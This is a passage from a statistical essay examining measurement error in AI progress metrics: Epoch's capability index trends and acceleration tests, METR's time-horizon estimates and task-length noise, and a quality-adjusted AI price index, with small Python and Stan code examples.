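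If the published errors were independent and the true values lay exactly on a line, the residual SD would be about 1.4. The actual SD is lower, which leaves no room for real differences between models from three developers. This is only weak evidence that something is wrong, because 13 data points can lie close to a line by luck. If the true values had an intrinsic scatter of 1 point, residuals this small would still occur about 7% of the time.

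The older models provide stronger evidence. The nine other than GPT-4 lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a residual SD of 0.46 points, while their published intervals imply measurement SDs of 1.4 to 3.8 points. Independent errors of that size would produce such a close fit in fewer than one in a hundred datasets.

Shared errors could explain why the residuals are smaller than the intervals suggest. An error that moves all the models together widens every model's interval without adding to the residuals. Ten of the 13 reasoning models are OpenAI's, so anything that inflates OpenAI's scores moves most of the points at once. The bootstrap intervals may also be too wide. This seems the more likely explanation for the nine older models, which include the anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score has no error by definition. If a shared error had shifted the other eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet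 would lie away from their line, but it is within 0.1 points of it. Selection also contributes, because a model can't set a record if its score falls far below the trend.

### How a shared error tilts the line

The band's width gives a rough indication of the size of the shared errors among reasoning models. The width changes with the date only because the 500 lines have different slopes and intercepts. It grows from 6.1 points in June 2025 to 10.1 in January 2027, which implies that the refitted slopes have an SD of about 1.6 points a year. That would put the 90% interval for the growth rate at very roughly 12 to 17 points a year. Independent errors with the SDs in the table would give the slopes an SD of only 0.84.

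The remaining variation is √(1.6² − 0.84²), or about 1.4 points a year. The anchors could account for all of it, because an error in the distance between them stretches or compresses the whole scale. If that error had an SD of 10%, a slope of 14.2 would vary by about 1.4. Some of the variation may instead come from the choice of models, because each refit apparently uses its own set of record-setting models.

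A stretched scale, like a drift in compute readings, does not affect the residuals. The ordinary standard error of 0.63 therefore does not include this error, while the spread of the 500 refits includes it to the extent that resampling benchmark scores reproduces it.

Refitting the index to resampled scores can't reveal other shared errors that change over time, either. Epoch uses each model's highest score across settings, and this alone would add about half a point a year to the growth rate if early reasoning models had one setting and recent ones had three. The new Bayesian index's treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H questioned, may have a similar effect, because the newest models are the most likely to have perfect scores. If developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks each year, that also adds to the measured growth.

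### Why the ratio matters more than the rate

GPT-5 came out 413 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's definition sets their scores 20 points apart, so the index had to rise by 17.7 points a year between those dates, regardless of the models' capabilities. If Epoch had chosen 130 and 140 as the anchor values, the reasoning trend would be 7.1 points a year.

The rate is meaningful only relative to the anchors. At 14.2 points a year, reasoning models advance by the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 every 17 months. At the older rate of 6.4, the same distance takes about three years. The ratio of the two rates, 2.2, doesn't depend on the anchor values. An error in the distance between the anchors also cancels, because it multiplies both rates by the same factor. An analyst can get an interval for the ratio by dividing one slope by the other within each bootstrap sample or posterior draw,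 which keeps the shared error from widening the interval.

The ordinary standard errors give a 90% interval of about 1.6 to 3.4 for the ratio. Most of this uncertainty comes from the older trend, whose slope has a standard error of 1.2. GPT-4 strongly affects that slope because it came out almost a year before the next record-setting model. Without GPT-4, the older slope is 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

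Measurement error can't explain GPT-4's position. The line through the other nine models would put it at about 116, but it scored 126.2, with a measurement SD of 2.8. GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, and no model beat it for a year. Epoch started the series with GPT-4 because it considers that model the first true frontier model in the data. Adding the earlier GPT-3.5, using its score of 118.6 from an older version of the index, gives a slope of 5.9 for the earlier period. So progress was slow on average from 2022 to early 2024, but it sped up before the first reasoning models appeared.

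Even a ratio depends on the spacing of the scale, because a stretch cancels out only if it is uniform. If the benchmarks that separate the newest models exaggerate only the gaps above 140, by 10%, the ratio will be nearly 10% too high.

### Choosing the record-setting models

Keeping only the highest scores favors those raised by luck, as in the earlier example of equally able models. If the errors in such models' scores are independent with an SD of 1.4 points, which is typical of the 13 models above, the highest score of five models will be 1.6 points too high on average, and the highest of 20 will be 2.6 points too high. If the number of equally able models grew from five to 20 over the 21 months of the reasoning trend, the record would rise by 1.0 point, or about 0.6 points a year, without any progress.

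The bias in the growth rate depends on whether competition at the top has increased, and Epoch's table suggests that it has not. Of the models released by mid-August 2024, seven were within 3 points of the best score. A year later there were three, and in August 2026 there were four. With an error SD of 1.4 points, going from three equally capable models to four adds only 0.3 points to the expected best score. The relevant SD is smaller if the models share part of the error, because shared error shifts their scores together without changing their order. Selection therefore probably accounts for little of the growth of 14 points a year.

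The list of record-setting models is uncertain. In Epoch's index from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, after more benchmark results had come in, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 0.2 points.

With posterior draws, it is tempting to let each draw choose its own record-setting models. The Python for this is short:

```python
slopes = []
for c in draws:          # one ECI per model, in order of release
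    best = np.maximum.accumulate(c)
    new = np.append(True, c[1:] > best[:-1])
    slopes.append(np.polyfit(t[new], c[new], 1)[0])
```

This carries the uncertainty about which model set each record into the slope, but it doesn't remove the bias. Because the Bayesian ECI gives capabilities a flat prior, its draws have about twice the error variance of the scores. For the five equal models, the highest value in a draw is 2.3 points too high on average, compared with 1.6 for the highest score. For 20 equal models, the highest value in a draw is 3.7 points too high on average.

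Draws work if the program also has a correct population distribution for the models' true values. Suppose the true values have an SD of 1 point around a common mean, and the errors have an SD of 1.4 points.

| Average height above the common mean | 5 models | 20 models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best true value | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Highest score | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Highest value in a draw, flat prior | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
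| Highest value in a draw, correct population | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

With the correct population, the draws vary across models just as the true values do, so their maximum matches the true maximum on average. The increase of 0.7 points is real, because the best model is better when there are more models.

Avoiding the bias this way requires specifying the population of models. For the ECI, that specification would have to include a trend over time and describe leading models separately from small, cheap ones. A simpler way to avoid the bias is to choose the models without looking at their scores, for example by taking every flagship release from the main developers.

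Fitting only the record scores also ignores periods without a new record. Epoch's reasoning trend ends with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 13 August no model had beaten it and the best score was 2.0 points below the trend line, but the fit leaves out those nine weeks.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI has looked for an acceleration several times with different methods. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, it fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set an overall record since late 2021. In the best fit, the growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024.

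To calculate the intervals, Epoch repeatedly drew whole models at random from the dataset, with replacement, and identified the record-setting models again each time. The intervals therefore include both intrinsic scatter and independent measurement error. But each random sample leaves out about 37% of the models, so its records can be lower than the observed ones but never higher. The interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning models came out in September. That fits the faster growth among the older models after GPT-4's long lead.

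The fullest test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which covers the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their average prediction error over the following six months.

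Separate straight lines for reasoning and older models predicted best across the first three measures. Reasoning models showed a sudden jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of older models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models.

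The study used unweighted least squares and ignored the published intervals, so GPT-4's ECI, with a measurement SD of 2.8, counted as much as o1's, with an SD of 0.9. To check how stable the ranking of curves was, Epoch dropped one model at a time and treated a curve as a serious alternative if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials. This test shows whether a single bad score could have decided the result, but not how errors in many scores at once would affect it.

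Independent errors in the scores are unlikely to have created the acceleration and should have made one harder to find. An error in a later score adds the same average amount to every curve's squared prediction error, so it makes the comparison noisier without favoring any curve. Errors in the earlier scores tend to worsen the predictions of flexible curves most, because those curves fit the noise more closely.

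Epoch also ran the analysis on four versions of the data:

- The models that set a record on release.
- The main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The best score available on each day.
- The same daily series with straight lines between records, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

The conclusions held in all four versions. The second is the most important check for selection bias because it includes flagship models whether or not they scored well. But the agreement can't reveal shared errors, since all four versions use the same scores. The three measures that accelerated also overlap. The ECI includes METR's time horizons and some of the mathematics benchmarks, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest.

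Part of the jump could be an artefact of taking each model's highest score across settings, because reasoning models have several levels of thinking effort. This could account for up to one point of the 4.7-point gap between Epoch's two September lines on the day o1-mini came out.

### A second acceleration in late 2025

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) assessed whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

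| Analysis | Change in growth | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Around April 2024 | 1.9 | 1.3–3.1 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | With reasoning models | 2–3 | |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, recomputed | With reasoning models | 2.2 | 1.6–3.4 (90%) |
| The same without GPT-4 | With reasoning models | 1.3 | |
| METR, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95%) |
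| METR, all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 | |

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, a wider range than the statistical interval. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure across all developers is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models. The early scores would then share an error, which neither a bootstrap nor more benchmarks of the same kind would correct.

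The exact ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one of the policy's thresholds depends on whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes ratios below and above 2.

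Epoch's public scores from September are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Anthropic's successive best models gained 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 18.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. The ratio is 1.4, but the second rate comes from five models released within seven months and has a standard error of 4.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a slowdown to slightly more than a doubling. A single score can also change the estimate considerably. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 from November raises the second rate to about 24 and the ratio to 1.9, although this rough update omits models released in between and mixes two versions of the index.

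In a comment on METR's findings, nostalgebraist's *Shortform* (2024), a running page of posts, points out that the record can speed up when only one developer does. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, overtook the rest and set the records. Anthropic's growth rate didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. On this account, training models to reason may have given each company the same one-time speed-up, at different times. A line through the records follows whichever developer is ahead, so it can't distinguish this from an industry-wide change. Fitting a separate trend for each developer could, but each line would be based on fewer models.

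The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a sudden jump at Anthropic's larger Mythos models, which makes the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It also suggests that the apparent break might be noise around a single line or a smooth curve. Epoch AI similarly notes that its own method for detecting accelerations assumes one sharp break, while real accelerations may be gradual.

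### The trend after the change of method

Epoch did not publish a new growth rate when it switched to the Bayesian index in November 2026. A week later, Bogaart and colleagues still linked to the September trend. They reported that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 had changed by only about 1 point on average. If changes of that size are unrelated to release date, they would typically shift the reasoning slope by about half a point a year.

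The new models matter more. The September line predicts a score of 167.9, with a band from 164.4 to 173.9, for 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 174, at the top of the band. Adding this score to the original 13 would raise the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year, which is more than two of the original standard errors. But a score that far from the anchors could easily be 2 or 3 points off, and the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was much closer to the line.

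The Bayesian draws allow a better treatment of cases where two models nearly tie for the highest score. For instance, Epoch estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst can add a population distribution for the leading models, then use the loop above to account for such probabilities in the growth rate. Computing the ratio of two growth rates from the same draws would also cancel the error in the anchors.

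## METR's time horizons and uncertain task lengths

METR measures progress in hours of human work, a more tangible unit than ECI points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model usually takes much less time than a person on tasks it can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

METR runs each model several times on many tasks, then fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time:

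logit(p) = β·(log h − log t).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero, so *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. This is an item-response formula with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. METR then regresses log *h* on release date to get a doubling time.

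Human time is the predictor in the first regression, so errors in it can bias the horizons. The horizons are the outcome in the second regression, so any bias in them that changes over time also biases the trend.

### From 170 tasks to 228

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method, using 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second task set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first set.

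| Task set | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks, original study | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| 170 tasks, more models | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| 170 tasks, more models | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | |

Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons since 2023 by a fifth. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

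METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's public analysis of errors in task lengths, from March 2026, predates this update and uses the 228 tasks.

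### Human time as a reading

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. In the original study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and 21 tasks had no timed success, so researchers estimated their lengths. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. In the newer task set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions.

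METR (2026) measured the noise in these task lengths in March. It used tasks with several successful attempts to measure how much completion times vary between people, and tasks with both an estimate and a timed success to find how far off the estimates are. A single attempt has a measurement SD of 0.78 in natural logarithms, or 1.1 doublings, and averaging two attempts lowers this to 0.8 doublings. An estimate has an SD of 1.05, or 1.5 doublings.

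### How the error stretches horizons

Let *x* be a task's true length in doublings (the base-2 logarithm of minutes) and w = x + e its recorded length, with classical error of SD τ. If the true lengths are roughly normal, with mean μ and SD σₓ, the best guess of a task's true length is the one used in regression calibration:

μ + λ(w − μ), where λ is the reliability ratio.

Tasks with the same recorded length have true lengths that scatter evenly on either side of this guess. The success curve is also symmetric about its 50% point. A model therefore completes half of these tasks when the guess equals its true log horizon, *H*. Setting the two equal and solving for *w* gives

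measured horizon = μ + (H − μ)/λ.

Each measured horizon is 1/λ times as far from the average task length, in doublings, as the true horizon. If the average task takes 30 minutes, σₓ is 3 doublings and τ is 1, then λ is 0.9. A true horizon of 8 hours is measured as 10.9 hours, and one of 3.75 minutes as 3.0 minutes. The measured growth rate is 11% too high, so a measured doubling time of 130 days corresponds to a true one of 144 days.

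These values are realistic for METR's longer tasks. Lengths spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours have an SD of 3.1 doublings. Including tasks as short as one second raises the SD to 4.8, and the same formula then gives an overstatement of only 4%.

With Berkson error, tasks recorded at two hours take two hours on average. A model with a true 50% horizon of two hours completes half of them, so the error does not stretch the estimated 50% horizon. It still makes the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon.

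Timed attempts have classical error, because one person's time scatters around the typical time. Researchers' estimates could have classical or Berkson error. For tasks that have both a timed length and an estimate, an analyst could check by regressing the log of the timed length on the log of the estimate. A slope of 1 would indicate Berkson error, and a slope below 1 would indicate at least some classical error.

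### Errors that depend on length

Leaving out failed attempts makes the recorded lengths of long tasks too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks they were making no progress on and mostly had to stop at eight hours. People often fail on long tasks, so the recorded times come from those who finished quickly. This compresses the top of the scale and makes growth look too slow, whereas classical error has the opposite effect.

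Survival analysis can include failed attempts by treating a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that it chose not to do this because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Some lacked the right expertise, for instance, and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early.

A test on SWE-bench Verified shows how much a length-dependent error can affect the estimated doubling time. Annotators sorted the benchmark's coding tasks into time ranges, which Kwa and colleagues converted to single figures, such as 3.9 minutes for "under 15 minutes". Four tasks from that range took contractors 33 minutes on average, while two from the range of one to four hours took about as long as expected. The two groups were therefore 2.0 doublings apart in measured length, rather than the 4.9 implied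 by the annotations. Time horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. An error of that size could account for the whole difference in doubling times, but six tasks are too few to calculate a correction.

Over METR's full range of tasks, the effect is smaller. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the estimated lengths were accurate for the shortest tasks and the overestimate rose steadily to a factor of two for the longest, growth would be overstated by about 8%. An error confined to the longest tasks would distort estimates of recent growth more. METR's note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that misjudging those lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

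### What the bootstrap covers

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then runs of the model on each task. It draws families first because models tend to succeed or fail at similar tasks together. Runs add less uncertainty than tasks do. On tasks of roughly two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

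The bootstrap captures variation from errors in the human times even though it never redraws those times, because each resampled task keeps the error in its recorded length. In the regression, a task recorded at twice its true length looks like one that is unusually easy for its length, and resampling tasks captures both kinds of variation.

Suppose 40 tasks determine a horizon. Among tasks of the same true length, difficulty for AI has a standard deviation of 2 doublings, and the recorded lengths have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 doubling. The horizon's standard error is then about √(2² + 1²)/√40, or 0.35 doublings, and the bootstrap gives about the same value. Redrawing the human times in every bootstrap round would count the length errors twice and widen the interval by about 10%.

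The bootstrap does not correct the stretching, because every resampled dataset has as much noise in its task lengths as the original. It also does not capture any error common to all the tasks. If METR's contractors take twice as long as the people a forecaster has in mind, every resampled dataset gives horizons twice as long as it would for those people, though the doubling time stays the same.

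All the models attempt the same tasks, so their horizons share errors. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. An interval for the slope reflects this only if each round of resampling gives every model the same tasks. In METR's March description, tasks are resampled separately for each model, which is fine for that model's own interval. But if an analyst fitted a trend to those samples, and the horizons' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the slope would be about 40% too wide. Errors in the longest tasks can instead make the interval too narrow, because they shift only the newest models' horizons, and shift them in the same direction.

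### METR's estimates of the effect

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by random noise based on the differences between people's times, and the forecast barely changed. This result is reassuring about the slope, but it does not measure the bias directly. Under the normal model, doubling the error variance stretches the scale further, by the same amount as the existing error did.

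In its March analysis, METR used this fact to attempt a correction called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). METR added increasing amounts of noise to the task lengths, refitted the horizon 200 times at each level, and fitted a curve to the results. It then extended the curve back to where the task lengths would have no noise at all. METR assumed that the logarithm of the horizon changes in proportion to the added error variance. The stretching formula implies the same relation, since 1/λ is 1 + τ²/σₓ².

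The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. METR considers a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% possible for frontier models. If the researchers' estimates carry Berkson error, SIMEX corrects for stretching that did not occur, so the reduction is too large.

For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. The simple formula would have predicted a noticeable change for GPT-5 too, but METR's task lengths are not normally distributed. Where tasks are spread evenly over a range of lengths, errors raise about as many tasks to a given recorded length as they lower to it, so they roughly cancel. Near the top of the range, few longer tasks can be wrongly recorded as shorter, so tasks recorded as very long tend to be shorter than their recorded lengths. METR also tried capping all lengths at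 eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

### Why the newest models are hardest to place

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain its success curve at long task lengths, and the regression has to extrapolate from the slope at shorter ones.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so its success rate falls to 50% after 1.39/0.4, or about 3.5, doublings. This gives a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours. With a slope of 0.5 the horizon would be 6.8 hours, and with a slope of 0.3 it would be 25 hours. Underestimating the slope therefore changes the horizon more than overestimating it by the same amount, even on a log scale.

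| Model | Tasks | Horizon | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 228 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 2.2× below | 2.0× above |
| o3 | 228 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 1.6× below | 1.7× above |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 1.8× below | 2.2× above |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 1.9× below | 2.3× above |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 289 min | 110–1,268 min | 2.6× below | 4.4× above |

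The last two rows are for the same model. Doubling the number of long tasks removed much of the upper tail. By May 2026, models had caught up with the new set too, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near the limit, details of the method also matter more. Until March 2026, a penalty term in METR's regression made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curves. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did well on a few long machine-learning tasks among them. Of the methods METR compared, giving all models the same slope best predicted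 results on held-out task families, and it made Claude Opus 4.6's horizon much less sensitive to noise in the task lengths.

If only the last few horizons are too high, they have a modest effect on the doubling time of a long trend. For example, if 12 models are spaced evenly over three years and the measured doubling time is 130 days, lowering the last horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time to 134 days, and lowering the last three by the same percentage lengthens it to 141 days. These errors distort the trend's shape more seriously, because they look like acceleration. An analyst who weights the points should also avoid summarising an asymmetric interval with a single standard error, because this makes a very high horizon look less plausible than it is given the data.

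### Independent refits

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits the task results and the trend together in Stan. It gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around a linear function of the log of the time humans take. The estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's 131 days. But exponential growth and three other curves fit the data about equally well, and their forecasts are very different. The average date at which the horizon reaches 125 years of human work is July 2032 with exponential growth and December 2029 with a quadratic curve.

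This refit treats human times as exact, an acknowledged limitation that makes its intervals too narrow. The assumption affects the 80% horizon most. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the refit gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes when the success rate is averaged over easy and hard tasks. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. In the comments, a statistician who works with METR suggested that the refit's scatter combines real differences in difficulty with errors in the estimated lengths. The statistician's Bayesian model, which handled timed and estimated tasks separately, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models.

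A joint program can separate the two kinds of scatter if it has the individual human times. In natural logarithms, the core would be:

```stan
len ~ normal(mu, sigma_len);           // true task lengths
attempt ~ normal(len[task_a], 0.78);   // successful human attempts
guess ~ normal(len[task_g], 1.05);     // researchers' estimates
d ~ normal(len, sigma_d);              // difficulty for AI
success ~ bernoulli_logit(beta * (log_h[ai] - d[task_r]));
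log_h ~ normal(a + b * t, sigma);      // trend in horizons
```

The two measurement SDs come from METR's comparisons, which leaves `sigma_d` to measure real differences in difficulty. An 80% horizon should average over those differences but not over the measurement error. Without the line for `d`, the program would raise its length estimate for any task that AI models found hard, whatever the human times were. The normal distribution for `len` is the weakest part of the program, because the bias depends on how the number of tasks falls at the longest lengths.

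*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the trend, including uncertainty from failed attempts and estimated task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, though some of this is double counting if the human times were redrawn on top of METR's bootstrap. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Even if the oldest models' horizons had risen by 28% and the newest models' by 47%, the difference would be 0.2 doublings, compared with the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

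Two other refits examine whether difficulty for AI rises linearly with log human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, finds a linear relation and gets a doubling time of about six months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fits a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024. Some of the rapid growth in that period may come from how METR's tasks are spaced, and more accurate human times would not remove this effect.

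## An AI price index under three treatments of measurement error

The spacing of a capability scale also affects estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Developers seldom cut a model's price. They usually release a better model at a similar price, so an index that follows the same models from month to month changes little. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that such a matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms) between January 2025 and July 2026. This index leaves out the gain to buyers who switch to a new model.

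Economists allow for better products with a hedonic regression, which relates price to quality. Here it is

log p = α + β·θ + δₜ + ε,

where *p* is the posted price per million tokens of a model in month *t* and θ is the model's capability. The price gradient β is the rise in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effects δₜ trace the price of a fixed level of capability, so if they fall by 0.5 in a year, the same capability costs 39% less.

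Zhu fits this regression in overlapping 13-month windows because the gradient changes over time. To build the index, Zhu keeps only the latest monthly change from each window and adds up the 18 changes.

### Prices, scores and a break in the data

The dataset has 21,024 monthly prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu took the August 2026 prices from live web pages and the earlier prices from archived pages, mainly those of Artificial Analysis. A hand check of 40 prices found no errors, but none of the 40 came from the archived pages.

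Price is the outcome in this regression, so independent errors in it would do little harm, but a change in how prices are collected is more serious. The first version of the paper used data through August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. When the source changed that month, 286 of July's 295 listings disappeared and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero. Ending the series in July lowers the estimated decline to 0.51 a year.

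Discounts could cause a slower drift. The index uses list prices, and if large customers have been getting bigger discounts each year, the prices they pay have fallen faster than the index. Nobody outside the companies knows whether discounts have grown.

The capability estimates come from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks in Epoch AI's database. They use the same item-response formula as the ECI, with normal noise added to the log-odds of each score. The noise has an SD of 0.449 for every benchmark, equivalent to about 11 percentage points at a score of 50%. Zhu tried giving each benchmark its own noise level, but the noise estimates fell to zero on benchmarks with few scores. Epoch's Bayesian version has priors that prevent this.

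The resulting capability estimates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI. Their standard errors vary from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135, mainly because some models have many more scores than others. The main comparisons cover 496 models with both a price and a capability estimate.

### How capability enters the rate

The regression has a separate effect for each month, so its residuals average zero within every month. It follows that

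δₜ − δₜ₋₁ = (change in average log price) − β·(change in average capability).

Over the 18 months, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so all of the quality-adjusted decline comes from the second term, the adjustment for rising capability. Average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year. A gradient of 1.00 therefore gives a decline of roughly 0.9 a year, and a gradient of 0.50 gives a decline a little under half as large.

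Errors in capability have little effect on the average gain, because independent errors mostly cancel across hundreds of models, but they flatten the gradient through attenuation. This makes the price appear to fall more slowly than it did, because the month effects pick up some of the extra price that buyers pay for more capable models, which offsets part of the decline. Attenuation had the opposite effect in the regressions on compute and date, where it made algorithmic progress look too fast.

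### Three treatments

The simplest treatment uses each capability estimate as if it were exact. The second is regression calibration, this time with a separate λ for each model. The calibrated version of an estimate θ̂ is

θ̃ = μ + λ·(θ̂ − μ), where λ = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + s²).

Here *s* is the standard error of that model's estimate, μ is the average capability of models first priced in the same month, and σ_θ² is the variance of true capability around that average. Zhu estimates σ_θ² as the variance of the estimates around μ minus their average squared standard error, which gives 0.275. A model with a standard error of 0.1 then keeps 96% of its distance from the average, and one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22%.

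The third treatment, which Zhu had registered in advance, uses plausible values. These are random draws of each model's capability from the range consistent with its benchmark scores. Education researchers developed the method for surveys in which each student answers only part of a long test. Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy explain it in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* with an example of basketball players from two schools. Players at the first school make 50% of their free throws on average, and players at the second make 70%. If a player makes 6 of 10 shots, the best guess of the player's long-run rate is 53% at the first school and 67% at the second. Survey organisations similarly use background information about students when they draw plausible values.

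An analyst runs the regression once on each set of draws and combines the results with Rubin's rules, which *Beyond screen time* (2026), a study of digital literacy, writes out in full. The combined estimate is the average over the *m* sets. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)·B,

where *W* is the average of the ordinary squared standard errors and *B* is the variance of the estimates across the sets. Zhu draws 20 values for each model. The 95% intervals below come from a bootstrap that resamples price listings, with the draws carried through it.

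| Treatment | Median price gradient | Yearly log decline | 95% interval | Fall in price a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates taken as exact | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.59–1.19 | 59% |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.43–1.07 | 53% |
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11–0.89 | 40% |

With point estimates, the price of a given capability halves about every nine months. With plausible values, it takes 16 months.

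### What the widths include

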